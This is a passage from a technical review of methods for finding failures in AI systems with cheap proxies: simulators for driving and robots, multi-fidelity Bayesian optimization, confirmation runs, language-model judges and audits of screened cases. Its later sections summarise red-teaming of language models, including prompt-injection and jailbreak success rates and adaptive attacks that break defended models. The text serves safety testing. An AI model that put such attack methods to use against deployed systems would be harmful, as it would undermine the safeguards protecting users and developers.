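The results behind these averages varied widely between pairs of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey (the small car's simulator), 99% of MultiSim's failures were valid for Dave-2 but only 25% for TCP, a network that also uses a planned route. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP and 55% for Dave-2. A pair of simulators that works for one driving program may therefore not work for another.

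A search can return a higher share of valid failures without finding more of them. For Dave-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as MultiSim's best pair of simulators, along with many more invalid ones. Requiring two simulators to agree therefore saved confirmation runs but didn't find more valid failures. The failures from the single-simulator search also had to pass a slightly harder test, because they had to recur five times in each of the other two simulators. For TCP, two of the three pairs found more valid failures than single-simulator searches.

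### Failures that occur in only one simulator

Requiring agreement also discards real failures that only one simulator can reproduce. BeamNG models a car as a flexible structure of connected points, while Udacity and Donkey treat it as a rigid body. If a car leaves the lane because its body flexes and shifts in a bend, only BeamNG might show it, and MultiSim would classify the failure as invalid. The study can't detect this loss because it counts a failure as valid only if the car fails in all three simulators.

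Keeping only the failures on which both simulators agree loses the most when one simulator is much more realistic than the other. In the 592 paired scenarios from *SimFusion*, the coarse simulator caught at most about a quarter of the detailed simulator's failures, so this rule would have discarded the rest. Requiring agreement makes more sense when the simulators are of similar quality and the tester has no reason to trust one over the other.

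The two methods therefore treat a predicted disagreement between simulators in opposite ways. SimFusion runs the scenario in the detailed simulator, because the disagreement suggests that the coarse result is wrong. One version of MultiSim uses a classifier to skip such scenarios, since a failure in only one simulator wouldn't count. In tests with its best pair of simulators, skipping them raised the median number of valid failures and shortened the median time to the first one. A tester could instead set the disagreements aside and run a sample of them on the target.

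Simulators can also agree and still miss a failure, if it depends on conditions that none of them includes. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco gave their three simulators the same sunny weather and similar-looking roads so that the results would be comparable. A network that fails in rain or low sun could pass in all three.

### From the simulator to a physical car

Biagiola and colleagues chose their target simulator because it models a real radio-controlled electric car, one-sixteenth the size of an ordinary car. They cite earlier tests in which three neural networks drove both the physical car and its simulated copy. The distributions of steering angles on the real track and in the simulator were statistically indistinguishable.

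This is useful evidence that the simulated copy reproduces ordinary driving, but weak evidence about failures. Two cars can use the same mix of steering angles over a whole drive even if one of them leaves the road at a bend. A statistical test that finds no difference may also have too little data to detect one. To measure precision and recall, the researchers would need to drive the physical car on the same difficult roads and record where it failed.

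The small car is also easier to simulate in some ways than a full-size car, because it is light and slow and puts much less force on its tires. Its mistakes on an indoor track also do little damage. A simulator that matches the small car well could still be wrong about a two-ton car braking on a wet road.

Neither Biagiola and colleagues nor the *SimFusion* team checked the failures they found on a physical vehicle. *SimFusion* confirmed the failures of Autoware Mini and FrenetiX only in simulation, although both systems run on full-size research cars. The robot trials in *WALL-SS* are stronger evidence about real-world failures because they compare individual failures in a learned simulator with failures of a real machine. But that robot failed more than half the time, so the trials don't show how well a simulator would find failures in a car that rarely fails.

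## Choosing the next test and its fidelity with Bayesian optimization

*SimFusion* proposes scenarios with an evolutionary search and uses a separate classifier to choose a simulator for each one. Bayesian optimization makes both choices with a single statistical model. After each run, the model updates its predictions for the untested cases, and a fixed rule picks the next case and the system to run it on based on those predictions. The method suits targets that a tester can run only tens or hundreds of times.

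### Predicting severity before a run

The model needs a *severity score*, a number that measures how close each case came to failure. Pass/fail labels give it little guidance because they don't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, measure the margin by which a run meets each safety requirement and use the smallest margin as the run's score. One of the programs they tested must keep a pole on a moving cart within 9 degrees of vertical. A run with a maximum tilt of 8 degrees has a margin of 1 degree, while a run that reaches 10 degrees has a margin of −1 and is a failure. In their paper a lower score is worse, but in the invented examples below a higher score is worse.

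A *Gaussian process* predicts the scores of untested cases on the assumption that similar cases have similar scores. A formula called the *kernel* turns the distance between two cases into a correlation between their scores. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before any testing, and the first case scores 2. For an untested case whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, the prediction is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For a distant case with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is only 0.2 and the variance is still 0.99. With many tested cases, the same calculation uses matrices:

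prediction = k K⁻¹ y

variance = v − k K⁻¹ kᵀ

Here y lists the observed scores and K holds the covariances among the tested cases. The row k holds the new case's covariances with the tested cases, and v is the new case's variance before testing.

The search then uses an *acquisition rule* to choose the next run. A common rule adds the standard deviation to the prediction and picks the case with the highest total. In the example, the total is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 for the nearby case and about 1.2 for the distant one, so the search stays near the severe result. If the first case had scored only 0.2, the totals would be about 0.76 and 1.02, and the search would move to the distant case. Shahrooei and colleagues use a different rule, *entropy search*, which picks the run that should most reduce uncertainty about where the worst case is.

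### Adding a proxy to the model

To use proxy results as well, a tester can model the target's score as

target(x) = ρ × proxy(x) + δ(x)

The number ρ is how much the target's score changes, on average, when the proxy's score changes by 1. The term δ(x) is the part of the target's score that the proxy can't explain, and it has its own Gaussian process. If a coarse simulator makes braking on wet roads look too easy, δ will be high for all wet-road cases, and a few target runs there will correct the predictions for the rest. A search with this model can therefore pick a case that the proxy passes, even though ordinary screening would reject it.

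In an invented example with a single untested case, the proxy's score has a variance of 1, δ has a variance of 0.25, and ρ is 0.9. The target's score then has a variance of 0.9² × 1 + 0.25 = 1.06. A proxy run uses 1 unit of the testing budget and a target run uses 20, and repeating a run on either system gives the same result.

| Next run | Variance removed | Cost | Removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
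| **Proxy** | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| **Target** | 1.06 | 20 | 0.053 |
| **Proxy again, after a proxy run** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Target, after a proxy run** | 0.25 | 20 | 0.0125 |

The proxy run comes first because it removes about 15 times as much variance per unit of cost as a target run. Repeating the proxy run would not reduce the variance further, because the remaining 0.25 comes from δ, which only a target run can measure.

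Now suppose that ρ is 0.2 and δ has a variance of 4. The target's variance is then 4.04, and a proxy run removes 0.04 of it. A target run removes all 4.04 but uses 20 times as much of the budget, so it removes 4.04/20 = 0.202 per unit of budget. This is about five times as much as the proxy run removes, so the target run is the better choice.

In general, with proxy variance V, δ variance D and costs c and C, the proxy run is the better first purchase when

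c/C < ρ²V / (ρ²V + D)

The right-hand side is the squared correlation between the proxy's score and the target's. It is 0.76 in the first example and 0.01 in the second, and the relative cost is 0.05 in both. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also describes a cheap source by its squared correlation with the target and its relative cost. Moss (2020), in *MUMBO*, gives an example with three versions of one function. The full version gives the most information per run, but the roughest gives the most per unit of cost.

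The calculation for a single case understates the value of a target run, because the run also improves the model's estimates of δ in neighboring cases. The calculation overstates the value of a proxy whose correlation with the target comes mostly from ordinary cases.

### A driving search with four frame rates

Osikowicz and colleagues' method, MFBO-Drive, searches for the scenario with the lowest driving score in a simulator that can run at 10, 20, 30 or 60 updates per simulated second. The score is the share of the route completed times the share of time spent in the correct lane, multiplied by 0.65 for each collision with a sidewalk and by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle. A car that completes its route and stays in the correct lane throughout but hits two vehicles scores 0.36.

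1. Spend the first 10% of the budget on random scenarios at random frame rates.
2. Fit a surrogate to all the results so far. It takes a scenario and a frame rate and predicts the driving score.
3. Pick the untested scenario that looks most promising at 60 updates, counting both predicted severity and uncertainty.
4. With a probability of 10%, run it at 60 updates. Otherwise, start from the lowest frame rate and use the first one whose predicted score is within a set tolerance of the prediction for 60.
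5. Add the result to the data, remove the scenario from the pool, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The team added the forced runs in step 4 because standard versions of the method ran too many simulations at low frame rates. Early in a search, the surrogate has few results at 60 updates, and it can settle on scenarios that look severe only at low frame rates. The problem probably reinforces itself, because a surrogate with little data on how results differ between frame rates will predict that they agree, so the search keeps choosing low frame rates and never collects the results that would correct the surrogate.

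The forced runs did not clearly help. Without them, the search was about 8% more efficient, and its final results were not significantly different. Osikowicz and colleagues kept the forced runs because some searches were unstable without them. Forcing half of all runs to 60 updates made the search 22% less efficient.

MFBO-Drive's main result is a 16.8% improvement over Bayesian optimization that ran only at 60 updates, with the same kind of surrogate and the same budget, equivalent to 100 full-fidelity runs. The improvement over random search was 36.7%. The measure is the gap between the worst scenario found so far and the worst of 100,000 scenarios, summed over the whole search and averaged over 50 searches.

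The advantage was statistically significant after a sixth of the budget but not after a third, and by the end the two methods had found equally severe scenarios. Part of the early lead may come from the random phase, where 10% of the budget covers about 20 scenarios at randomly chosen frame rates, compared with 10 at 60 updates. Because the lead disappears, the method is most useful to someone who can do only a few dozen full-fidelity runs. The result also comes from one simulator and one simple driving program, and the proxy differed from the full simulation only in skipping some updates.

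Because step 5 never repeats a scenario, the search may return one that it ran only at 10 updates. The researchers could check the true score because they had already run all 100,000 scenarios at 60 updates. Anyone else would need one more run at 60 updates to confirm the result.

MFBO-Drive uses a *random forest* as its surrogate, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and treats the spread between them as uncertainty. Each scenario was a list of 461 numbers, many of them codes for categories such as road type, and a Gaussian process with default settings predicted scores far worse than guessing the average. The random forest explained 83% of the variation in held-out scores. That figure may overstate its accuracy on new scenarios, since the data contained every scenario at all four frame rates. If the random split put one scenario's results in both the training and the test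 data, the forest was partly tested on scenarios it had been trained on.

### Misleading proxies

A bad proxy can make the search worse than using no proxy. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (2022), Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues ran a standard method on a mathematical test function, the target, with each of two proxies. A query to either proxy used a fifth as much of the budget as a query to the target. The method converged faster than a search on the target alone when the proxy was a biased version of the target, but it never did as well as that search when the proxy was an unrelated function. In a variant where a query to the unrelated proxy used 80% as much of the budget as a query to the target, the method still spent 82% of its budget on that proxy.

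With enough target runs, the two-fidelity model could in principle learn that ρ is close to zero, and the search would then stop using the proxy. But the search makes few target runs as long as the proxy still appears to give more information for the compute it uses.

Mikkola and colleagues propose running an ordinary target-only search in parallel. At each step, both searches suggest a run, and the target-only suggestion is the default. The method takes the other suggestion, which may be a proxy run, only if it meets two conditions:

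- The combined model is already fairly certain of the target's score for the case that the target-only search wants to run.
- The suggested run should provide enough information about the best possible score per unit of cost.

The method runs the target when the combined model's prediction for it is uncertain, whereas MFBO-Drive's forced runs happen at random. When the method skips a target run, it gives the target-only search the combined model's prediction instead.

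Mikkola and colleagues prove that, with high probability and the budget for one extra target run, the result can be only slightly worse than that of a target-only search. How much worse depends on how cautious the tester makes the first condition. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of runs, and they say it is useful only in the first rounds. The proof also assumes that the tester knows the correct kernel, but in practice the tester has to estimate it from the data.

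The experiments are more reassuring than the theorem. In one test with one informative proxy and two that were irrelevant or not worth the budget they used, standard methods made about 40% of their runs on the two poor proxies, while the cautious version mostly avoided them. Caution sacrifices some performance when the proxy is good. In a test with a very accurate proxy that used a tenth as much of the budget per run as the full system, one cautious version kept most of the benefit, but another fell behind its standard counterpart in the second half of the budget. *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (2022) instead tries to identify severely biased proxies so that the tester can drop them.

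### When several fidelities beat one

*Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024) systematically varied the cost and accuracy of a lower-fidelity source and found the largest savings when the source was inexpensive and closely related to the target. The paper also cites earlier work that suggested a cost of about 0.05 relative to the target. Many proxies for AI systems exceed that ratio, including MFBO-Drive's lowest frame rate and the coarse simulators in *SimFusion*. *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives similar conditions and warns that more training data doesn't always make the surrogate more accurate.

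In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues tested simple control programs on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, and landing a lunar lander. They made the low-fidelity simulator by adding noise to the sensors or rounding some numbers to two decimal places. Using both simulators cut the number of full-fidelity runs by 10% to 24%, but it did not always find the worst failures. For the lander, a full-fidelity search reached an average margin of −0.55, where lower means a worse failure, compared with −0.36 and −0.49 for the two searches that mixed simulators.

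The savings in that study are partly hypothetical, because the team assumed that a full-fidelity run takes five times as much compute as a low-fidelity one. Adding noise and rounding to a simulator is unlikely to make it five times faster. Even with the assumed ratio, moving a fifth of the runs to the low-fidelity simulator saves only 16% of the compute.

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, replaced the assumed costs with measured ones, added three driving tasks, and tried a third, intermediate simulator. The savings below are reductions in the cost of finding one real failure, compared with Bayesian optimization at full fidelity.

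| Task | Price of a full run, in cheap runs | Saving with two simulators | Saving with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pole on a cart** | 20.8 | 49.5% | 32.4% |
| **Lunar lander** | 4.5 | 65% | 69% |
| **Highway driving** | 14.5 | 26% | 18% |
| **Merging** | 2.6 | 58% | 2.7% |
| **Roundabout** | 27.2 | 70% | 61% |

One passage in the paper gives the cart and merging figures in the opposite order, but the order shown here fits the paper's discussion. It also fits the published shares of runs for merging, where half of all runs were at full fidelity with three simulators, compared with 8% with two.

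The third simulator helped only in the lander task. In the other tasks, it mostly took runs away from the lowest-fidelity simulator and didn't find enough extra failures to justify using it.

Using a simulator that needed far less compute didn't guarantee a large saving. In highway driving, the two-simulator search ran 89% of its tests on a simulator that used a fourteenth of the compute, so its average test used about 83% less than a full-fidelity test. It saved only 26% of the compute per failure, which implies that it found less than a quarter as many real failures per test as a full-fidelity search did. A full-fidelity method that concentrates on the region around the worst case found so far also beat the three-simulator search in highway driving.

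Shahrooei and colleagues weighted the simulators by multiplying the difference in running time by a measure of how closely the simulators' outputs matched, so an inaccurate simulator counts as slower than it is. This should make the search less likely to use that simulator, and it may understate the time saved. However, the team had to check failures from the lower-fidelity simulators at full fidelity, and they don't say whether the savings account for the time those runs took.

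### Weighing how common a scenario is

A search for the worst case can use up its tests on situations that almost never happen. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, gives priority to failures in common situations. Its method, BAMS, starts from a large collection of recorded driving segments and predicts the probability p that the planner fails on each. The uncertainty about a segment is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. BAMS picks the run that should most reduce the total uncertainty over all segments, relative to the resources the run uses.

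A group of 500 similar segments with p = 0.3 contributes 105 to that total, while a single unusual segment contributes at most 0.25. One run in the large group can improve the predictions for all 500, so the search tests that group first.

The experiment used 44,911 segments, each with 32 simulated continuations. The severity score was based on how close the car came to a collision, and the most severe 1% of segments, about 449, counted as failures. The low-fidelity version of a test used 5 of the 32 continuations and took 16% of the computation. After using the equivalent of 50 full tests to train the model, each method chose about 2,250 segments for full testing, favoring those most likely to fail. Choosing segments at random found 4.8% of the failures.

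| Share of failures found | Training runs chosen at random | Training runs chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Full tests only** | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| **Full and cheap tests** | 46.0% | 51.1% |

Most of the improvement over random testing came from using a surrogate model. Low-fidelity tests added 9 to 12 percentage points, and the acquisition rule added 2 to 5. A tester with little time could reasonably start with a Gaussian process trained on some random runs.

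The low-fidelity test here is a noisier measurement of the target, not a coarser simulator. It uses the same planner and physics, so it doesn't leave out any cause of failure present in the target. BAMS models the low-fidelity score as the target's score plus an independent error, which suits this kind of proxy well. The experiment doesn't show how well BAMS would work with a simulator that leaves out the car's sensors.

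### Searching for many distinct failures

Parashar and colleagues look for failures that differ from one another. In each round, their method clusters the scenarios already tested. It then shortlists candidates that are far from every cluster or lie between two of them, and drops those whose predicted severity is below the failure threshold. It groups the remaining candidates and tests the target on the one nearest each group's center.

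The predicted severity combines a surrogate, trained on target results, with a local correction from the proxy. For each candidate, the method takes n nearby scenarios that have both a surrogate prediction and a proxy result, plus k others nearby that have only a proxy result:

severity = (mean prediction for the n) + β × (mean proxy score for the k − mean proxy score for the n)

Suppose the surrogate predicts an average severity of 0.40 for 10 neighbors. The proxy's average is 0.30 on those 10 and 0.50 on 100 other neighbors, so the 10 look milder than the neighborhood as a whole. With β = 0.8, the corrected severity is 0.40 + 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.56.

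The method calculates β from the local relationship between the proxy's scores and the surrogate's predictions. If the two are unrelated, β is zero and the proxy has no effect. By the paper's formula, the correction can reduce the variance of the local estimate by at most the squared correlation, which is about 2% for a correlation of 0.15 and 25% for 0.5. The correction can't remove the surrogate's own errors, because it uses the surrogate's predictions of the target instead of real results.

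| Task | Proxy | Target | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nuPlan** | Replay of a recorded drive | Simulation that responds to the planner | Too little time before a collision |
| **SIMPLER** | Simulated robot arm | The same task with different visuals | The arm doesn't grasp and lift a can |
| **Quadruped** | Simulated walking robot | Physical Unitree Go2 robot | The robot doesn't follow the commanded speed |
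| **KITTI** | Synthetic copies of street scenes | Real camera images | The vision system misses too much of the vehicles |

On nuPlan, where the correlation was only about 0.15, the full method found failures in 32% of its tests, compared with 35% for a version without the proxy. The full method's failures were slightly more varied, especially the most severe ones, but the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated searches.

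On KITTI, where the correlation was about 0.5, the gain was clearer. Adding the proxy raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14% to 24%, with failures about as varied as before. The share of failures that the surrogate identified rose from 18% to 49%. The version without a proxy averaged just as many samples, so the gain came from the proxy's information. Very severe failures remained rare, at 2% of tests without the proxy and 3% with it.

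Searching for varied failures reduced the number found. When Parashar and colleagues removed both the diversity term and the grouping on KITTI, the share of tests that found a failure rose to 32%, but their measure of variety fell from 0.78 to 0.48. A developer who wants to fix different problems would probably prefer the shorter, more varied list.

The walking robot is the only physical machine among the four targets. In 30 tests, about 20% of the scenarios the method ran were severe failures, and BAMS found none. But the team ran only two searches per method, and the failures they describe happened when the robot came close to the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. Some of those commands might have been harmless in a larger room. The simulator and the physical robot also used different control programs, so they differed in more than physics.

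The robot-arm search found scenarios in which the arm grasped the can in the proxy but failed in the target. Screening would have rejected these scenarios, so finding them is an advantage of using proxy scores as evidence instead of as a filter. The paper doesn't report how many there were.

### Searches without a distance, and language-model prompts

Parashar and colleagues warn that their method needs a representation in which nearby scenarios are similar. A Gaussian process has the same requirement. A simpler search can avoid it by learning about each setting separately.

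*SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) used such a search to choose both the driving scenario and 16 simulator settings, such as the update rate, shadows and how far the camera can see. The method counts how often each possible value of each setting has done well. It then uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible success rate for each value from those counts and picks the value with the highest draw. Draws for a value with few trials vary widely, so the method still sometimes picks it.

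For 500 rounds, the method ran each scenario in both a full simulator and an adjustable one. It rewarded a scenario value if the car failed in the full simulator, and a simulator setting if the two simulators agreed and the adjustable one stayed under a time limit. Because only 17% of random scenarios failed, rewarding agreement can favor a simulator that rarely shows failures. This risk should shrink as the search moves toward scenarios that fail more often.

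After training, the method found failures 18 times as fast as random testing in the full simulator. This was because its runs took about a quarter of the time and 74% of them found a failure, compared with 17% of random runs. With two other time limits, the method was only eight or nine times as fast, mainly because fewer runs found failures. Schlichting and colleagues didn't compare it with an adaptive search in the full simulator. Treating settings separately can also hide dangerous combinations. If a car fails only when it is both raining and dark, neither condition alone will look especially dangerous.

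None of these experiments searched over prompts for a language model, where distance is harder to define. Changing one word can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, and two prompts with no words in common can exploit the same weakness. A tester could measure the distance between prompts by comparing their *embeddings*, lists of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. But prompts on the same subject don't always cause the same failures. If the distance is poorly defined, a Gaussian process would raise its predictions for prompts that merely resemble a failing one, and the search would waste runs on them.

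A pilot study can test a proposed distance measure before the search begins. The tester scores a few hundred prompts on the target, running each several times so that random variation doesn't hide the pattern, and checks whether neighboring prompts have more similar scores than random pairs. If they don't, the Gaussian process will predict scores no better than guessing.

A tester could also search over settings and let a template write the prompt. In Voroshilov's simulated asset manager, the settings could be the number of complaints from the manager and whether the instructions say who may receive the emails. Three complaints are closer to four than to ten, so a Gaussian process could use the count directly. The search would find only failures that some combination of the settings can produce, so the tester would still need other methods to find failures that depend on unexpected wording.

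## Confirming candidates and checking what the screen rejected

A proxy search ends with a list of flagged cases to confirm on the target. In an invented example, the proxy screens 100,000 cases, flags 5,000 and passes 95,000. The tester then runs the target once on each flagged case, and the target fails on 1,000 of them. As in the earlier examples, a proxy run uses 1 unit of resources and a target run uses 100.

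### Preparing the list

The first step is to remove duplicates, because each one uses up a target run and inflates the count of failures. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each text, but this doesn't catch rewordings. When they compared the successful attacks by meaning, they found 63 from one participant that shared a template. Together, these attacks worked on 9 models and in 21 scenarios. A developer would probably want to treat them as one problem.

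A tester can group flagged cases in the same way and start with a few from each group. If one case passes, others in its group may still fail, since a small change in wording can turn a pass into a failure.

The tester should also define failure before seeing any target results, because it's tempting to loosen the definition when few cases fail. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models 20 times each, and a judge model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label. With only two labels, the figure was 17.8% if partial compliance counted as a failure and 11.4% if it counted as a refusal.

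The tester should record the exact model version, the date, the sampling settings, the agent's instructions and tools, and which safeguards were on. The date matters because companies often update their models without notice. A case that fails only with the safeguards off reveals a weakness in the model, but the deployed system may still block that failure.

### How many runs each case needs

A case that fails only sometimes can pass many runs in a row. If it fails 10% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run and about a 10% chance of passing 22 in a row.

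Running all 5,000 flagged cases 22 times would take 110,000 target runs, more than running the target once on every case in the pool. It takes fewer runs to test each flagged case once, then repeat the cases that failed and a sample of those that passed. The tester should estimate a case's failure rate from the repeat runs only. If 1,000 cases each fail 10% of the time, about 100 of them will fail the first run, and each of those will have an observed failure rate of 100%.

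Turning off random sampling reduces the variation without removing it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), models that always chose the most likely next word gave exactly the same reply only 12% to 58% of the time, and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs. If the deployed system samples at random, the confirmation runs should too.

Failing at least once is different from usually failing, and it becomes more likely with more runs. Angell and colleagues measured both, using the maximum and the average over ten answers. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that prompt injections with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25.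 The attacks must therefore have failed on nearly every attempt in some cases and succeeded easily in others.

The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to learn. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95.1%. Three runs may therefore be enough to show what a model usually does, but they are far too few to find a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns against treating three clean samples as evidence that a model never fails.

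### When the judge is wrong

Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, so testers usually have a language model judge them. In several recent checks, these judges usually agreed with human labels. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety verdict on 269 of 300 conversations in *DailySafe* (2026). In *LPS-Bench* (2026), where the judge had specific criteria for each case, DeepSeek-R1 matched the human raters on 202 of the 210 agent runs on which they agreed. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched the raters on 109 of the 128 runs on which they agreed. They disagreed on another 32, so this figure covers only the clearer cases.

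Overall agreement hides the direction of the errors, which matters more for confirmation. Three studies give enough detail to work it out:

- In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged answers from agents with memory. It caught 175 of 177 unsafe answers but also marked 112 of 678 safe ones as unsafe.
- In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge of audio-language models caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers and wrongly marked 43 of 314 safe ones.
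- *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that 94.4% of the answers its judge called unsafe really were. The published figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe answers and wrongly marked about 13% of the safe ones.

Here is what each judge would report for the 5,000 flagged cases, of which 1,000 really fail, if its error rates stayed the same:

| Judge tested on | Failures caught | Passes marked as failures | Failures reported | Share that are real |
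|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents with memory** | 99% | 17% | 1,650 | 60% |
| **Audio-language models** | 98% | 14% | 1,530 | 64% |
| **Tense and language** | 87% | 13% | 1,390 | 62% |

The proxy's true precision is 20%, but its measured precision with these judges would be between 28% and 33%. More than a third of the "confirmed" failures would be false. The third judge did much better in its own study because about 72% of the answers there were unsafe, which left few safe answers to mislabel.

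Repeating runs makes false alarms more likely if one bad verdict is enough to confirm a case. The judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* wrongly marked 4.5% of safe answers from agents without memory as unsafe. If its errors were independent, a case that never fails would have a 64% chance of getting at least one "unsafe" verdict in 22 runs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms.

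A second automated judge may not help much in confirming a candidate failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four safety judges on attack outputs, half of them harmful, and their accuracy was only 51% to 59%. Another judge had already flagged all these outputs, so the test left out most of the easy refusals and doesn't show that judges are this poor in general. But a tester who uses one judge to check another's positive verdicts is also giving it only flagged outputs. For several kinds of request, the four judges were consistently wrong and nearly unanimous, so a majority vote wouldn't have fixed those errors.

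An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on which model judges it. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran one attack method on Qwen2-7B with three small judge models, and the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so some of the gap may come from differences in the attacks. The paper's alternative judging method infers what request a reply would answer and compares it with the original request. This method narrowed the range to between 36% and 48%, but it misses many real successes.

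A tester who has human labels for a sample can correct the reported total. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches and w the share of passes that it wrongly marks:

real share = (reported share − w) / (s − w)

For the first judge in the table, this gives (0.33 − 0.165) / (0.989 − 0.165) = 0.20, the true precision. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this kind of correction and adds confidence intervals. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so a person still has to read each failure that goes on the final list.

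The sample should come from the target, because a judge's error rates on the proxy may not carry over. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If the target has longer runs than the proxy, the same judge will have different error rates on it. In the paper's own simulation of four agents, applying one correction to all of them gave success rates that were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points.

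Some failures leave a trace that software can check, such as a deleted file or a completed payment, but those checks need testing too. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted errors in the records of agents that had done medical tasks correctly. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Language-model judges combined with a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors.

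### Replaying a case or adapting it

A tester can check a flagged case by *replay*, which means running it unchanged on the target, or by *adaptation*, which means repeatedly altering it in response to what the target does. If a replay doesn't reproduce the failure, this wording didn't work on the target in those runs, but the target may still have the same weakness and fail when the wording changes.

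In CAISI's experiments with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. Government testers from the US and UK then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. A tester who only replayed the old attacks would have judged the model far more robust than it was.

The gap between failure rates on fixed and adapted attacks varies between systems. *SecOPD* (2026) tested two defended models. One failed on 28.9% of fixed prompt injections but 94.0% of the attacks that an automated attacker adapted to it. The other failed on 1.3% and 9.0%, respectively. Replaying fixed attacks alone can also make the weaker defense look stronger. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the defense that did better against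 fixed attacks on GPT-OSS-20B let through 57.4% of adapted ones, compared with 37.0% for the other defense.

Adaptation takes many more target runs. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), successful attacks on two defended versions of Qwen3-4B took a median of 11 rounds of changes on one and 19 on the other. If each round takes one target run, adapting all 4,000 flagged cases that passed the replay would take roughly 44,000 to 76,000 runs. The total would be higher, because the medians leave out attempts that never succeeded. A tester could instead adapt one case from each of 50 groups, with a limit of 20 runs per case, which would take at most 1,000 runs.

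Failures found by adapting flagged cases belong in a separate count, because the proxy may have contributed little to finding them. To check, the tester can run the same adaptive search from ordinary cases, using the same number of runs. If that search finds failures just as often, starting from flagged cases didn't help.

### Auditing the cases that passed

Confirming candidates doesn't show how often the target fails on the 95,000 cases that the proxy passed. If the tester runs the target on a random 300 of them and none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among all 95,000 is about 1%, as in Kaur's calculation.

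One percent of 95,000 is 950, nearly as many failures as the 1,000 that the screen found, so the proxy's recall could be anywhere from 51% to 100%. If one of the 300 had failed, the best estimate would be about 320 missed failures and the upper bound about 1,500. The audit by Sorokin and colleagues found that missed failures were far more common than that with their coarse simulators.

A tighter bound requires a much larger audit. To show that the screen missed no more than 100 failures, the tester would need about 2,850 runs without a failure. That is more than half the 5,000 runs already used for confirmation, but it may be worthwhile if someone plans to rely on the screen to find most failures.

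With one run per case, the bound applies to the average chance of failure in a single run, not to how many of the 95,000 cases could ever fail. If every case had a 1-in-200 chance of failing on each run, the audit would have a 22% chance of finding no failures. Running 300 different cases once each gives more information about the average than running 30 cases ten times each.

Judge errors can make the audit undercount or overcount failures. If the judge misses 13% of failures, the upper bound rises from 950 to about 1,090. If it wrongly marks 4.5% of passes as failures, 300 passing runs would produce about 14 false failures, so a person should read every apparent failure.

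A *stratified audit* divides the rejected cases into groups and samples each at its own rate. Suppose 5,000 rejected cases nearly failed on the proxy, and the target fails on 4% of them. A simple random audit of 300 cases would include only about 16 of these near misses and would have roughly an even chance of finding no failures among them. If the tester instead splits the 300 runs equally between the near misses and the rest, the 150 near-miss runs should find about six failures, which scales up to an estimated 200 in that group. But the other 90,000 cases then get only 150 runs. If none of those fails, the upper bound for that group alone is about 1,780 missed failures.

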